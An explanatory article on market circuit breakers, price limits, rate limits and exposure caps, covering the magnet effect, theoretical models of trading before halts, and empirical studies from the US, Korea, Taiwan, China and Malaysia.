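# How traders and learning algorithms adapt to trading pauses, rate limits and exposure caps

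## What are trading pauses, rate limits and exposure caps, and who adapts to them?

A trading pause stops buying and selling for a fixed time once a price has moved by a set amount. An exposure cap limits how large a position, loss or amount of spending one trader or program may have, and a rate limit restricts how many orders, requests or other actions one user may make in a given time. Stock exchanges, fund managers and software companies use these rules to contain damage when events move too fast for anyone to check them. Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, in *Circuit Breakers*, surveyed 44 trading venues in 2016 and found that 38 had some safeguard against sharp price moves, and that 92% of the exchanges that answered the question published their thresholds in full. Traders and programs can therefore usually look up what triggers a safeguard and plan around it.

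### How an order book moves a price

Most exchanges match trades through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people stand ready to buy (bids) and to sell (offers). Take a stock with these orders waiting:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $25.20 | 400 |
| Offer | $25.10 | 200 |
| Bid | $25.00 | 300 |
| Bid | $24.90 | 200 |
| Bid | $24.60 | 500 |
| Bid | $24.20 | 1,000 |

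Someone who sells 1,000 shares at once uses up the top three bids and gets $24.78 a share on average. The best remaining bid is $24.20, about 3% lower than a moment before. Traders call this movement price impact, and they call a market liquid when people can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. If the seller had sold 500 shares, waited for buyers to refill the book, and then sold the other 500, the average would have been $24.96. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) found that prices in two flash crashes fell further for a while than their model predicted from the quantity sold, which suggests that rapid selling makes these temporary drops larger.

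New orders may not arrive to replace those that have been filled. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review by the economist Lucy Ackert for the UK Government Office for Science, describes how a large automated sale of index futures hit the US market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when traders were nervous, and they withdrew their orders. More than 300 securities traded at prices 60% or more below where they had just been, some as low as one cent, and recovered within about 20 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell about 9%, short of the 10% fall then needed to halt the whole market.

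### Halts, price limits and moving bands

A circuit breaker halts trading in a whole market when an index moves by a set percentage. (Clapham and colleagues, like many writers, use the term more loosely to cover all the related safeguards.) The US version tracks the S&P 500, an index of large companies, and measures falls from the previous day's close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor page from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, a fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) before 3:25 p.m. stops all trading for 15 minutes. The same falls later in the afternoon do not halt trading. A 20% fall (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closes at 7,000, the next day's triggers are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600, which anyone can calculate the night before. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reports that on 9 March 2020,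 trading lasted less than five minutes before a fall triggered Level 1.

Regulators have changed these numbers several times. The first US circuit breaker, introduced in October 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points, which became a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. When it first tripped, on 27 October 1997, the 350-point trigger then in force amounted to a fall of only about 4.5%. The Dow ended the day down 554 points, or 7.2%. The exchanges switched to percentages the following April.

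A price limit forbids trades beyond a set distance from a reference price but lets trading continue within it. Futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, have long set daily limits. When Ackert wrote, Chicago's CME Group barred trades in corn futures more than $0.40 a bushel from the previous close. US stocks get a similar rule for the new overnight sessions, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which Nasdaq and NYSE Arca scheduled to begin on 6 December 2026. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the floor is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the ceiling is 20% above the higher. A stock that closes at $50 and slips to $46 on evening news can trade overnight between $36.80 and $60.

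Trading does not pause automatically when a stock reaches the edge of that band. Orders outside the band do not go through but other trading continues, which is why MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) describes the band as a limit and not a halt. The stock's main exchange can still halt it, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. Overnight volume made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), so one large order can use up the orders at many price levels.

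During regular trading hours, individual US stocks are subject to Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which combines a moving price band with a trading pause. The LULD Plan was a response to the 2010 flash crash, and the SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. Each stock's reference price is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes, and it is updated only if at least 30 seconds have passed and the new average differs by at least 1%. The width of the band around that price depends partly on the stock's tier. Tier 1 contains the members of two large-company indexes and some exchange-traded products, and Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

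| Previous close | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

The widths double in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3.00. Before then, a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25.00 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes and may add five more. In 2025, stocks entered 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses followed, about one for every nine, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

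Because the band follows the price, it restricts sudden moves but allows large gradual ones. A heavily traded stock that falls 1% every minute stays within about 3.5% of its reference price, so it never reaches the edge of a 5% band, even though it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour. A daily price limit would stop that fall.

South Korea has a narrower kind of pause, the sidecar, which stops only program trading, meaning orders that computers send for many stocks at once. On the main market, the Kospi, program orders stop for five minutes when futures on the Kospi 200 index stay at least 5% above or below the previous close for one minute (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). On the smaller Kosdaq, the futures must move 6% and the share index 3% in the same direction. The rule is meant to keep sharp moves in futures from spreading to shares through automated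 orders. It dates from 2001, and by 23 September 2026 it had been triggered a record 49 times that year on the Kospi.

### Limits on one trader, one user or one fund

Other safeguards restrict a single participant while the market keeps running. An exposure cap might limit how many futures contracts one trader may hold, set the loss at which a bank closes a trader's positions, or limit how many dollars a software agent may spend on a task. The restriction usually does not lift after a set time, so a trader who has reached a position cap cannot add to the position until it shrinks.

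A rate limit caps activity over a period of time, so its effect depends on how that period is measured. Suppose a web service accepts 60 requests a minute and resets its counter on the minute. A user can send 60 requests in the last second before noon and 60 more in the first second after it. A counter that always covers the past 60 seconds prevents this.

A withdrawal gate lets a fund suspend withdrawals when its liquid assets run low. In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule allowing gates at some money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many investors treat like bank accounts. If less than 30% of a fund's assets could be turned into cash within a week, its board could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days. The SEC abolished that rule in 2023.

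### The case for a pause

Circuit breakers came out of the crash of October 1987. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by the banker Nicholas Brady, wanted a planned pause so that traders could settle what they owed, everyone could see who was still solvent, and exchanges could publicise lopsided orders to attract buyers. People who trade futures put down a cash deposit, or margin, and must top it up as losses mount. A sharp fall sends thousands of them looking for cash in the same hour, and those who can't find it have to sell, which pushes the price down further. A fifteen-minute pause gives them time to wire the money.

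*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) offers a theory of how a halt can bring buyers back. An investor may be glad to buy the stock above at $24. On a calm day she knows roughly what price her order will get. During a surge of selling she doesn't, because the book may change before her order arrives. Greenwald and Stein call this transactional risk. She can set a maximum price, but she can't adjust it to what other people's orders reveal. So she and others like her stay out, and the price falls further than any change in the stock's worth would justify. A halt gives her time to see the imbalance and place an order knowing more about the price she will get.

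Under the Korea Exchange's rules for its Kosdaq market, traders may only cancel orders during a 20-minute halt. The exchange then collects bids and offers for ten minutes and restarts trading at a single price.

In Greenwald and Stein's model of a single stock, the effect of a halt depends on why buyers are missing. If buyers are worried about the price at which their orders will execute, a halt can bring them back. If they think the company is worth less than it was that morning, a halt only delays the fall, and anyone who needs cash that day cannot sell during the halt. The risk of being unable to sell gives traders a reason to sell before the halt, which is the basis of the magnet effect, the claimed tendency of a price to speed up toward a limit because the limit is there.

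### Rules that change the behaviour around them

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the US economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of equations estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that the equations describe people's choices, which depend on the rules people expect to face, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". In one of his examples, past data showed lower unemployment when inflation was higher. But if a government tries to keep unemployment permanently low by keeping inflation permanently higher, workers and firms will build the inflation into wages and prices, and the trade-off will disappear.

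Anyone who uses market history to set a halt threshold faces the same problem. US records from before October 1988 show how people sold when the market was down 6% and a 7% fall didn't trigger a halt. A halt at 7% changes the decision a seller faces at 6%, so those records can't show how people would sell under the new rule.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His example came from Britain, where equations linking the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates had fitted well through the 1960s. After 1971 the authorities relied on that link to steer the money supply through interest rates, and money grew far faster than the equations predicted. Trading pauses can have a similar effect.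 If a 7% fall in prices triggers a halt, some falls of that size may come from people hurrying to trade before the halt, so a 7% fall becomes a worse sign of panic than it was when nothing depended on it.

### Four responses to a known threshold

The simplest response is to act before the safeguard takes effect. A shareholder sells after a 6% fall because a halt at 7% would stop her from selling, and a fund's investors ask for their money back before the fund restricts withdrawals.

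Some people may want the safeguard to trip, or may profit when it does. In the order book above, with the lower band at $23.75, a seller could use up all four bids with 2,000 shares, then offer more at $23.75 to start the 15-second clock. The 2,000 shares would sell for $48,980, compared with $50,000 at the opening bid, so the attempt would cost about $1,020. It would cost far more in a deep book. US law forbids price manipulation, but exchanges still worry about it. Three of the exchanges that Clapham and colleagues surveyed kept details such as the width of their price ranges secret to prevent deliberate triggering. Traders can also use a halt lawfully, for example by holding back a purchase until the reopening auction.

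A trader can also move to another venue, often a satellite market, which is a smaller venue that trades the same or a closely linked asset. Only 32% of the exchanges with safeguards in the 2016 survey coordinated them with other venues. Fifteen exchanges answered for both a share market and a derivatives market, which trades contracts such as futures whose value depends on the shares. Five of them had no safeguard in the derivatives market.

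Splitting means dividing activity so that no single part reaches the limit. A trader at a position cap opens a second account, a software user signs up for several access keys, and a seller spreads a large sale across the morning so that the price doesn't drop 5% in any five-minute stretch. Spreading out a sale is often just good trading. The patient seller in the order-book example got a better price and moved the market less, which is what the band's designers would want. But opening a second account defeats the purpose of the cap, because the total exposure is as large as before.

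### People, fixed programs and programs that learn

A person can do any of these things after reading the rule once. An algorithm with fixed rules does only what its programmer wrote. The program behind the big futures sale of May 2010, for example, was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time, according to the staffs of the two US market regulators. As panic pushed volume up, it sold faster. Such a program sells ahead of a halt only if someone writes that into its code, though its fixed rules can still accidentally push the price to the threshold.

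A learning algorithm is different because its programmer specifies a goal but not how to reach it. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours those that earned more. Suppose the reward is the cash from selling one share by the end of the day. The share has fallen from $100 to $94, and the program can sell now or wait. On half of such days the price recovers and waiting brings $97; on the other half it keeps falling and waiting brings $92. Waiting earns $94.50 on average, so the program learns to wait. Now suppose a halt at $93 blocks selling on the days when the price keeps falling, and trading reopens at $89. Waiting then earns $93 on average, so the program learns to sell at $94.

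The program now sells ahead of the halt, although none of its code mentions halts. Of the two sorts of algorithm, only the one that learns can discover a response that nobody programmed. Real halts are rare, so it would get few such trials outside a simulator. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model decides on actions and carries them out through software tools, can work out a response without any trials, as a person would, if its operator gives it the text of the rule.

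## Why might a halt threshold pull prices toward it?

The fear of being unable to sell during a halt can move prices even on days when no halt happens. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave this idea a formal model. Traders in it would normally spread their trades over time to reduce price impact. When a halt might block the later trades, they bring those trades forward, even though trading so much at once costs them more. The extra selling pushes the price down further, so a rule meant to limit price swings can make them larger. (He also modelled traders who can switch to a second market.)

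### What it costs to wait

The incentive to sell before a halt can be strong. In a hypothetical example, a seller has two lots of shares. A lot sold on its own fetches 0.10 less than the current price. If she sells both at once, each fetches 0.20 less, so she loses 0.40 in total. If she sells one now and the other after new buyers arrive, she loses only 0.20. But if a halt comes between the two sales, she has to sell the second lot at a much worse price when trading reopens, losing 1.00 on it and 1.10 in total.

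If the chance of a halt is *p*, spreading the sales costs 0.20 + 0.90*p* on average, while selling both lots now costs 0.40 with or without a halt. The two costs are equal when *p* is 2/9, or about 0.22. Above that, she should sell everything immediately.

Her decision also affects *p*, because selling moves the price toward the threshold. Suppose many sellers are in her position, and the chance of a halt is 0.10 plus 0.5 times the share who rush.

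| Share of sellers who rush | Chance of a halt | Average cost of spreading sales | Cost of selling both lots now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Sellers have no reason to rush if nobody else does, but if everybody else is rushing, they expect to lose more by waiting. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the tipping point between them is about 24% of sellers. If a rumour makes 20% of sellers rush, the rest still do better by waiting and the rush fades. If it makes 30% rush, the others join in, even if the company's prospects haven't changed. Every seller then pays 0.40, compared with an average of 0.29 in a calm market, and a halt is six times as likely.

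The result depends on how close the price is to the threshold and how much the sellers can move the market. If the price has already fallen so far that the chance of a halt is 0.25 before anyone rushes to sell, calm is no longer stable and everyone sells. In a market deep enough that a full rush adds only 0.10 to the chance of a halt, that chance never gets above 0.20, and no rush can sustain itself. The example leaves out that a crowd of sellers also drives down the price each of them gets today, which would slow a rush.

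### Investors who disagree and borrow

Subrahmanyam assumed that his traders had shares to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) instead models investors who disagree about what the stock is worth and choose their holdings accordingly. A magnet effect still appears, even though the market has no panic, inside information or shortage of buyers. The figures below come from a 2017 draft of the same title by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, which uses an earlier version of the model.

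There are two groups, optimists and pessimists. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than they could with their own money. The pessimists sell short, meaning they sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. The price settles at an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth, so if the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price stays close to their valuation. Borrowing is safe enough while the market is open, because an optimist can sell a few shares each time the price drops and so never owes more than she owns.

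In the model, investors can't trade from the start of a halt until the end of the day, and the stock's value can fall to anything above zero in the meantime. An optimist who went into the halt with borrowed money could be ruined before she could sell. The investors are so cautious that no possible gain makes up for a risk of losing everything, so the optimists repay all their loans by the time the halt begins. The pessimists close their short positions for the same reason.

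When the halt begins, someone has to hold every share, and nobody is borrowing. The optimists can hold only as much stock as they can buy with their own wealth, so the pessimists must put all of their wealth into stock too. They will do that only if the price is low enough. So the price has to equal the pessimists' valuation, even if they own only a tenth of the wealth.

The optimists anticipate this, so they begin selling to pay down their loans as the price nears the threshold. The draft calls this "self-predatory" trading because their own sales lower the value of what they still hold. Bad news then lowers the price in two ways. It reduces what everyone thinks the stock is worth, and it moves the price from near the optimists' valuation toward the pessimists'. A given piece of bad news therefore moves the price more than it would without the threshold, which is why volatility rises as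 the price falls.

In the draft's main example, the stock's underlying value has a volatility of 3% a day, the halt comes 5% below the opening price, and pessimists expect the value to grow by two percentage points less over the day than optimists do. A quarter of the way through the day, the price near the threshold is up to 1.2% lower than it would be without the rule. This gap is modest, but most of it opens up over a short stretch of falling prices, so volatility at the threshold reaches 6%, almost double what it would otherwise be. The effects are smaller late in the day, when a halt would leave traders stuck for less time. With a quarter of the session remaining, the price gap is at most 0.3%, and volatility peaks at 4.5%, compared with 3% without the rule.

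Higher volatility as the price falls also makes returns negatively skewed, meaning that large falls are more likely than large rises. Suppose the price moves one point up or down, and then moves up or down again, by two points if it first fell and by half a point if it first rose. The four equally likely results are gains of 1.5, 0.5 and 1 and a loss of 3. They average zero, but the only large move is a fall.

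In their draft, Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect by comparing the chance that a price above the threshold will fall to it within 10, 30 or 90 minutes with and without the halt rule. Far from the threshold, the two chances are almost the same. Closer in, the chance is higher with the rule, and the gap widens until the price is so near that it will almost certainly reach the threshold either way. Choosing a threshold by counting how often the market fell that far before the rule existed would therefore underestimate how often the halt will trip, which is the problem Lucas described. The error grows as the threshold gets tighter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also models the expected chance of a halt as feeding back into the price. It too finds a magnet effect, which is milder if volatility triggers the halt instead of price.

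The 6% figure in the draft's main example depends heavily on the assumption that a stock can lose almost everything during a halt. In the basic model, the halt rule raises volatility most when there are few pessimists, because the price then has the furthest to fall from the optimists' valuation to the pessimists'. Chen and colleagues also tested a second version, where the stock's value moves in 500 small steps a day and can't fall by more than about half. Optimists can then keep some borrowed money through a halt, because they know the largest loss they could face. The results barely changed when optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth. When they owned 90%, the same share that produced the 6% figure, the halt rule raised the price and reduced volatility.

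Whether the rule appears to calm the market can also depend on the measure. In the main example, the rule makes gaps of more than 6.5% between the day's high and low less likely, but gaps of 4.5% to 6.5% more likely. A regulator who looked only at the largest gaps would think the rule was working, even though days of very high volatility, measured by adding up all the movement within each day, become more common.

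Halting trade also helps some investors in this model. Investors trade partly to share risk, for instance when someone who holds more stock than she can afford to lose sells to someone better able to bear the loss, and stopping that trade hurts both of them. But investors also trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average when they do, so a halt limits their losses. In the draft's example, where the pessimists are wrong, the optimists end the day with an average of 90.36% of the wealth under the halt rule and 90.43% without it. The 2024 article concludes that a halt can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on which kind of trading matters more.

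### A test on index futures

The US market-wide circuit breaker tripped only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, so a direct test of halts would have had almost no data. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, a 2024 article from MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes a test that instead measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold throughout the trading day, whether or not a halt followed. The test used records of individual trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the S&P 500 index, from April 2013, when the current version of the rule took effect, to 2020.

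As the market got closer to a halt, volatility rose at an increasing rate, returns became more negatively skewed, and trading volume climbed above its usual level. The model predicts all of these changes.

It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration the halt rule caused. A market that has fallen a long way is usually volatile whether or not a halt is near, and a worsening crisis could produce the same pattern. The index reached a threshold on only four days in the sample, all within a ten-day period in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The data fit the model, but they would also fit a weaker magnet effect during a worsening crisis.

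### A crash as a run

A bank run starts when depositors withdraw money they don't need because they fear that others will empty the bank first. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model some crashes in the same way. Investors in their model can trade in two periods, and in either period they may all suddenly need cash at once. A dealer buys whatever they sell but lowers the price as its holdings grow. No investor has private information. Some investors sell in the first period even though they don't yet need cash, so that they are ahead of the others if the need arises in the second. Bongaerts and colleagues call this upfront trading. If the need never arises, these investors have accepted a lower price unnecessarily.

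*Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012) uses an earlier, simpler model in which investors can need cash only in the second period. Its formulas make it easy to see when a halt helps. Suppose a share is worth $100 on average, and the price falls to $90 if everyone sells at once. If the dealer has already bought some shares in the first period, anyone who sells in the second gets less. An investor who needs cash but can't sell because of a halt ends up with the equivalent of $80.

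With a 60% chance of the cash need and no halt rule, an investor who waits while everybody else sells has a 60% chance of having to sell last, at $80, and a 40% chance of keeping a $100 share. Waiting is worth $88 on average, so she sells now at $90, and so does everyone else. If a rule halts trading when the price falls by more than $8, the rush would push the price to $90 and trigger the halt, so nobody sells in the first period. Everyone then sells at $90 if the cash need arrives and keeps a $100 share if it doesn't. That is worth $94 on average, so the halt prevents a run that would have left them all worse off.

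With only a 5% chance of the cash need, the same rule does harm by raising the share of investors who sell early from about 5% to about 10%. Investors know that if the cash need arrives, the wave of selling will trip the halt and trap them with $80, so more of them sell early. These early sales are too few to trip the halt, so the rule doesn't prevent them.

| Chance of the cash need | Average value per share, no halt | Halt after a fall of more than $8 | Halt after a fall of more than $3 |
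|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $99.47 | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| 60% | $90.00 | $94.00 | $88.00 |

The $3 rule is worse than no rule at either probability. When the cash need is likely, the rule stops the run but also stops the sales people need to make.

In the later model, people can also need cash in the first period. This makes the regulator's problem harder, because a wave of selling may come from people who need money now or from people who are only worried about the future, and the price looks the same in both cases. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that the threshold should depend on which is more likely. It should be loose if people probably need cash now, so that they can sell, and tight if a future need is moderately likely, because much of the early selling will be wasteful. They illustrate how to estimate the two probabilities from data and identify conditions under which a market is better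 off without a circuit breaker.

In their model, a tight threshold can backfire in another way when the chance of a future cash need is small but not zero, and they suggest that this fits the failure of China's circuit breaker. Investors don't know where in the queue their orders will be filled. Without a halt, someone who joins a rush might be last and get a terrible price. A tight halt makes selling early more attractive because it limits how far the price can fall before trading stops, and so how much a seller can lose. Suppose this protection cut the two-lot seller's cost of selling both lots at once from 0.40 to 0.30. She would then rush once the chance of a halt passed 1/9 instead of 2/9, and the tipping point would fall from 24% of sellers to about 2%.

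### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether the selling before a halt would have happened anyway. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders have to trade, so a halt can only make them do it at a worse time. In the run models, much of the early selling serves no purpose, so preventing it is a gain. In Greenwald and Stein's theory, a halt helps by bringing back hesitant buyers. Chen and colleagues assume a market without flaws, so a halt can correct nothing except bad bets. They chose this assumption to measure the costs of halts, and they acknowledge in their draft that a case for the benefits would need a market with flaws.

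The discount at the threshold also depends on how long the halt lasts. The draft's halt lasts for the rest of the day, but a Level 1 halt in the US lasts 15 minutes of a 390-minute trading day. If the pessimists expect two percentage points less growth over a whole day, the two groups' valuations differ by roughly 0.08% over 15 minutes, and the discount would nearly vanish. It would stay large only if investors disagreed far more than in the example, which is plausible in a crisis, or expected the first halt to lead to a longer one.

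The models' predictions also differ for rising prices. By Subrahmanyam's reasoning, a buyer who fears being locked out also hurries, and her buying pushes the price up toward the ceiling. Chen and colleagues find the opposite in their draft. When an upward halt begins, the optimists again have to give up their borrowed positions, and the price again has to satisfy the pessimists. This holds the price back as it nears the ceiling and makes it less volatile. Evidence that prices speed up toward upper limits would therefore favour the fear of being locked out over the borrowing explanation.

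### When a halt reassures sellers

All of these arguments for a magnet effect assume that being caught in a halt is bad. If traders expect the market to reopen in better order, they have less reason to rush to trade before a halt. In the two-lot example, a seller caught by a halt loses 1.00 on her second lot. If she expected buyers to return during the pause, so that she would lose only 0.30, spreading her sales would cost at most 0.40 even if a halt were certain. Selling everything now also costs 0.40, so rushing would never be the better choice. The magnet effect in the example therefore depends on what traders believe about the reopening.

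Subrahmanyam gave an argument for pauses in a later review for the UK Government Office for Science, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. Brokers who suspect that traders can't top up their margin in time place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a set level. Those sales push the price down and trigger more stop-loss orders. A pause gives traders more time to top up, so brokers have less reason to place those orders, and it may also bring buyers back to a market that had only sellers.

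Few episodes test this. On 27 October 1997, US trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after a 30-minute halt, but selling had not slowed, and 24 minutes later the Dow reached the second threshold, which closed the market early. According to Subrahmanyam's review, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that the order book was unusually thin the next day because traders were reluctant to resubmit expired orders. The same review describes a study by Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993) of the Tel Aviv exchange, which closed during the crash of 1987 because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. The study found that the closure smoothed prices around the crash but made no difference to how far they eventually fell.

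The US halts of March 2020 give the idea more support. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the four halts with changes in a comparison group. Right after each reopening, stocks were more volatile and bid-ask spreads were wider. But trading volume also rose, and purchases went especially to the stocks that had fallen hardest. Greenwald and Stein expected a pause to attract such buyers. The buyers' return doesn't show that anyone sold less before a halt because they expected the halt to help.

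Laboratory experiments can test this by running the same market with and without the rule. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) ran nine experimental markets under three regimes: no interruption, a temporary halt, and a closure. Participants who faced a mandated closure traded earlier for fear of being locked out, as Subrahmanyam predicted. But in these small markets, circuit breakers did not push prices further from the asset's true value or change trading profits. The most important factor was how unevenly information was spread among the participants.

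In *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2019) tested the claim that a halt gives people time to cool off. Their participants feared a future need for cash, as in the run models, but received news over time about whether that need would arise. When the news was reliable, a halt could make participants better off by making them wait long enough to learn the truth, which they would not have done on their own. When the news was unreliable, the halt could make their trading worse.

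## Do prices speed up as they near a limit?

Ackert and colleagues could run the same laboratory market with and without a halt. Researchers who study real exchanges see each day only once, under whatever rule was in force. Any price that reached a limit must also have been moving toward it, and some of that movement would look like acceleration even if traders didn't know about the limit.

### Acceleration from coin flips

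Suppose a price goes up or down by one point every few minutes, with equal probability, and a limit lies three points above the start. Now take only the days on which the price first touches the limit on its fifth move. Three paths do this:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Path B | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Path C | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
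| Average | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +1 | +1 |

The price seems to triple its speed near the limit, although every move was a coin flip. The last move has to be up because it ends at the limit. The move before it also has to be up, because a down move would have started at the limit, which means the price had already touched it. Anyone who collects limit hits and looks at the moves before them will see this pattern, whether or not the limit affects how anyone trades.

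Real prices can also rise at a growing speed on an exchange with no limits, because good news may reach traders over an hour or so and because some people buy whatever has just gone up (momentum trading).

### Separating the limit from the momentum

One approach compares shares that hit a price limit with near-misses, such as shares that rose 9% under a 10% limit and then turned back. But the near-misses probably had weaker news, and they turned back by definition, so the two groups differ in more than whether they touched the limit.

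Other researchers model the next price move as a function of the distance to the limit. They include every moment at which a share stood, say, one point below its upper limit, even if the price then fell back. This avoids the coin-flip illusion, because a coin-flip price one point below the limit still rises only half the time. Hsieh, Kim and Yang (2009) applied this method to the Taiwan Stock Exchange in *The magnet effect of price limits*. They found that the closer a share was to its upper limit, the more likely its price was to rise next, and the closer it was to its lower limit, the more likely its price was to fall.

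A share near its upper limit has already risen a lot that day, so this method still has to allow for momentum. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, allowed for it in a model of five-minute returns in Taiwan, where the limit was 7% a day. Their data covered 345 shares from January 1998 to March 1999, according to Wan and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits*. Prices still sped up toward the upper limit, and simulated trading strategies showed that the effect was large enough to matter to a trader. The evidence was weak for the lower limit.

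When the width of the limit changes, researchers can also compare how the same shares trade under the old and new rules. This comparison is imperfect because other things change between the two periods too.

### Korea's wider limit

On 7 December 1998 the Korea Stock Exchange widened its daily price limit from 12% to 15%. Du, Liu and Rhee (2005), in *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, studied 385 shares in the months before and after the change. They split the half hour before each limit hit into ten three-minute intervals and measured how many standard deviations the price movement in each was above that share's normal level. In the last three minutes before a share hit its upper limit, the movement was 3.2 standard deviations above normal under the 12% limit and 2.5 under the 15% limit.

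They then fitted a curve, *a* + *bt* + *ct*², where *t* is the number of the interval and *c* measures acceleration. If *c* is 0.06, speed rises by 0.12 standard deviations more in each interval than in the one before.

Du and colleagues started from limit hits and looked back at the prices that led up to them, so *c* would probably be positive even if each price move were a coin flip. They therefore also applied an imaginary 12% limit to the data from after the change, when the real limit was 15%, and measured how prices approached it.

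| Upper limit | Acceleration of price | Acceleration of trading volume |
|---|---|---|
| Real 12% limit, before the change | 0.062 | 0.102 |
| Real 15% limit, after the change | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| Imaginary 12% limit, after the change | 0.021 | 0.041 |

Prices accelerated three times as much toward the 12% line when it was a real limit as when it was imaginary. The acceleration toward the imaginary limit is roughly the part that comes from selection and momentum. The rule might have caused the rest, which is about two-thirds of the acceleration toward the real 12% limit and a little under half of the acceleration toward the 15% limit.

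Neither subtraction isolates the magnet effect. Korean share prices rose 66% in the earlier months and 20% in the later ones, so momentum was probably stronger before the change, and the exchange lengthened its morning session on the same day. These differences would exaggerate the effect. But the imaginary hits came from days when the share went on to reach 15%, so the real limit may already have been attracting buyers at 12%, which would hide some of the effect.

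Du and colleagues also drew imaginary limits of 12% and 15% for 587 shares on Nasdaq, a US exchange that had no price limits at the time. Prices accelerated by similar amounts toward both, so acceleration alone is no evidence of a magnet effect. The similarity also makes it less likely that Korean prices sped up more before 12% simply because smaller rises are faster.

Other exchanges have since made similar changes. In *Effectiveness of price limits*, Qi (2023) studied ChiNext, a Chinese market for growth companies, which widened its limit from 10% to 20% in August 2020. Qi confirmed that price limits delay price adjustment to news, push volatility into later days and interfere with trading. In July 2026 China raised the limit for main-board shares under a risk warning from 5% to 10% (Global Times, 2026). Ordinary main-board shares already had a 10% limit, so researchers could use them as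 a comparison group to account for other changes that month.

### Mixed results from other price limits

Malaysia's limit is much wider, at 30%, and shares rarely reach it. Sifat, Mohamad and Hamid (2018), in *An investigation of magnet effect via overnight returns*, compared hits with near-misses for 150 shares from 1994 to 2017. They tested how well a share's overnight price change predicted a rise as large as the limit. From 1994 to 2002, each extra percentage point of overnight gain raised the odds of such a rise by about 9% in the near-miss group and 24% in the hit group. The gap was similar in the two later periods.

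This is weaker evidence than Korea's. The overnight gain is part of the day's rise, and a share with very good news tends to have both a large overnight gain and a good chance of hitting its limit. The data were also daily, so they can't show whether prices sped up in the last few minutes. At the lower limit, a more flexible version of the model showed a magnet effect in all three periods, but the main model showed the opposite in two of them.

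Studies of Chinese markets disagree more sharply. Wong, Liu and Zeng, in *Can price limits help when the price is falling?*, found that Shanghai shares approached their limits at increasing speed, with heavier trading and larger price swings, though volume was below normal near the lower limit. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, argue that prices slow down as a limit gets close.

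*Effects of Price Limits* (Gao, U and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, compares shares of the same companies that trade in mainland China and in Hong Kong. Only the mainland shares have daily limits, so the comparison doesn't depend on a choice of days. The mainland shares had the greater risk of extreme returns. This counts against the idea that limits make shares safer, but it provides little evidence on whether prices speed up near a limit, and the two markets also attract different investors.

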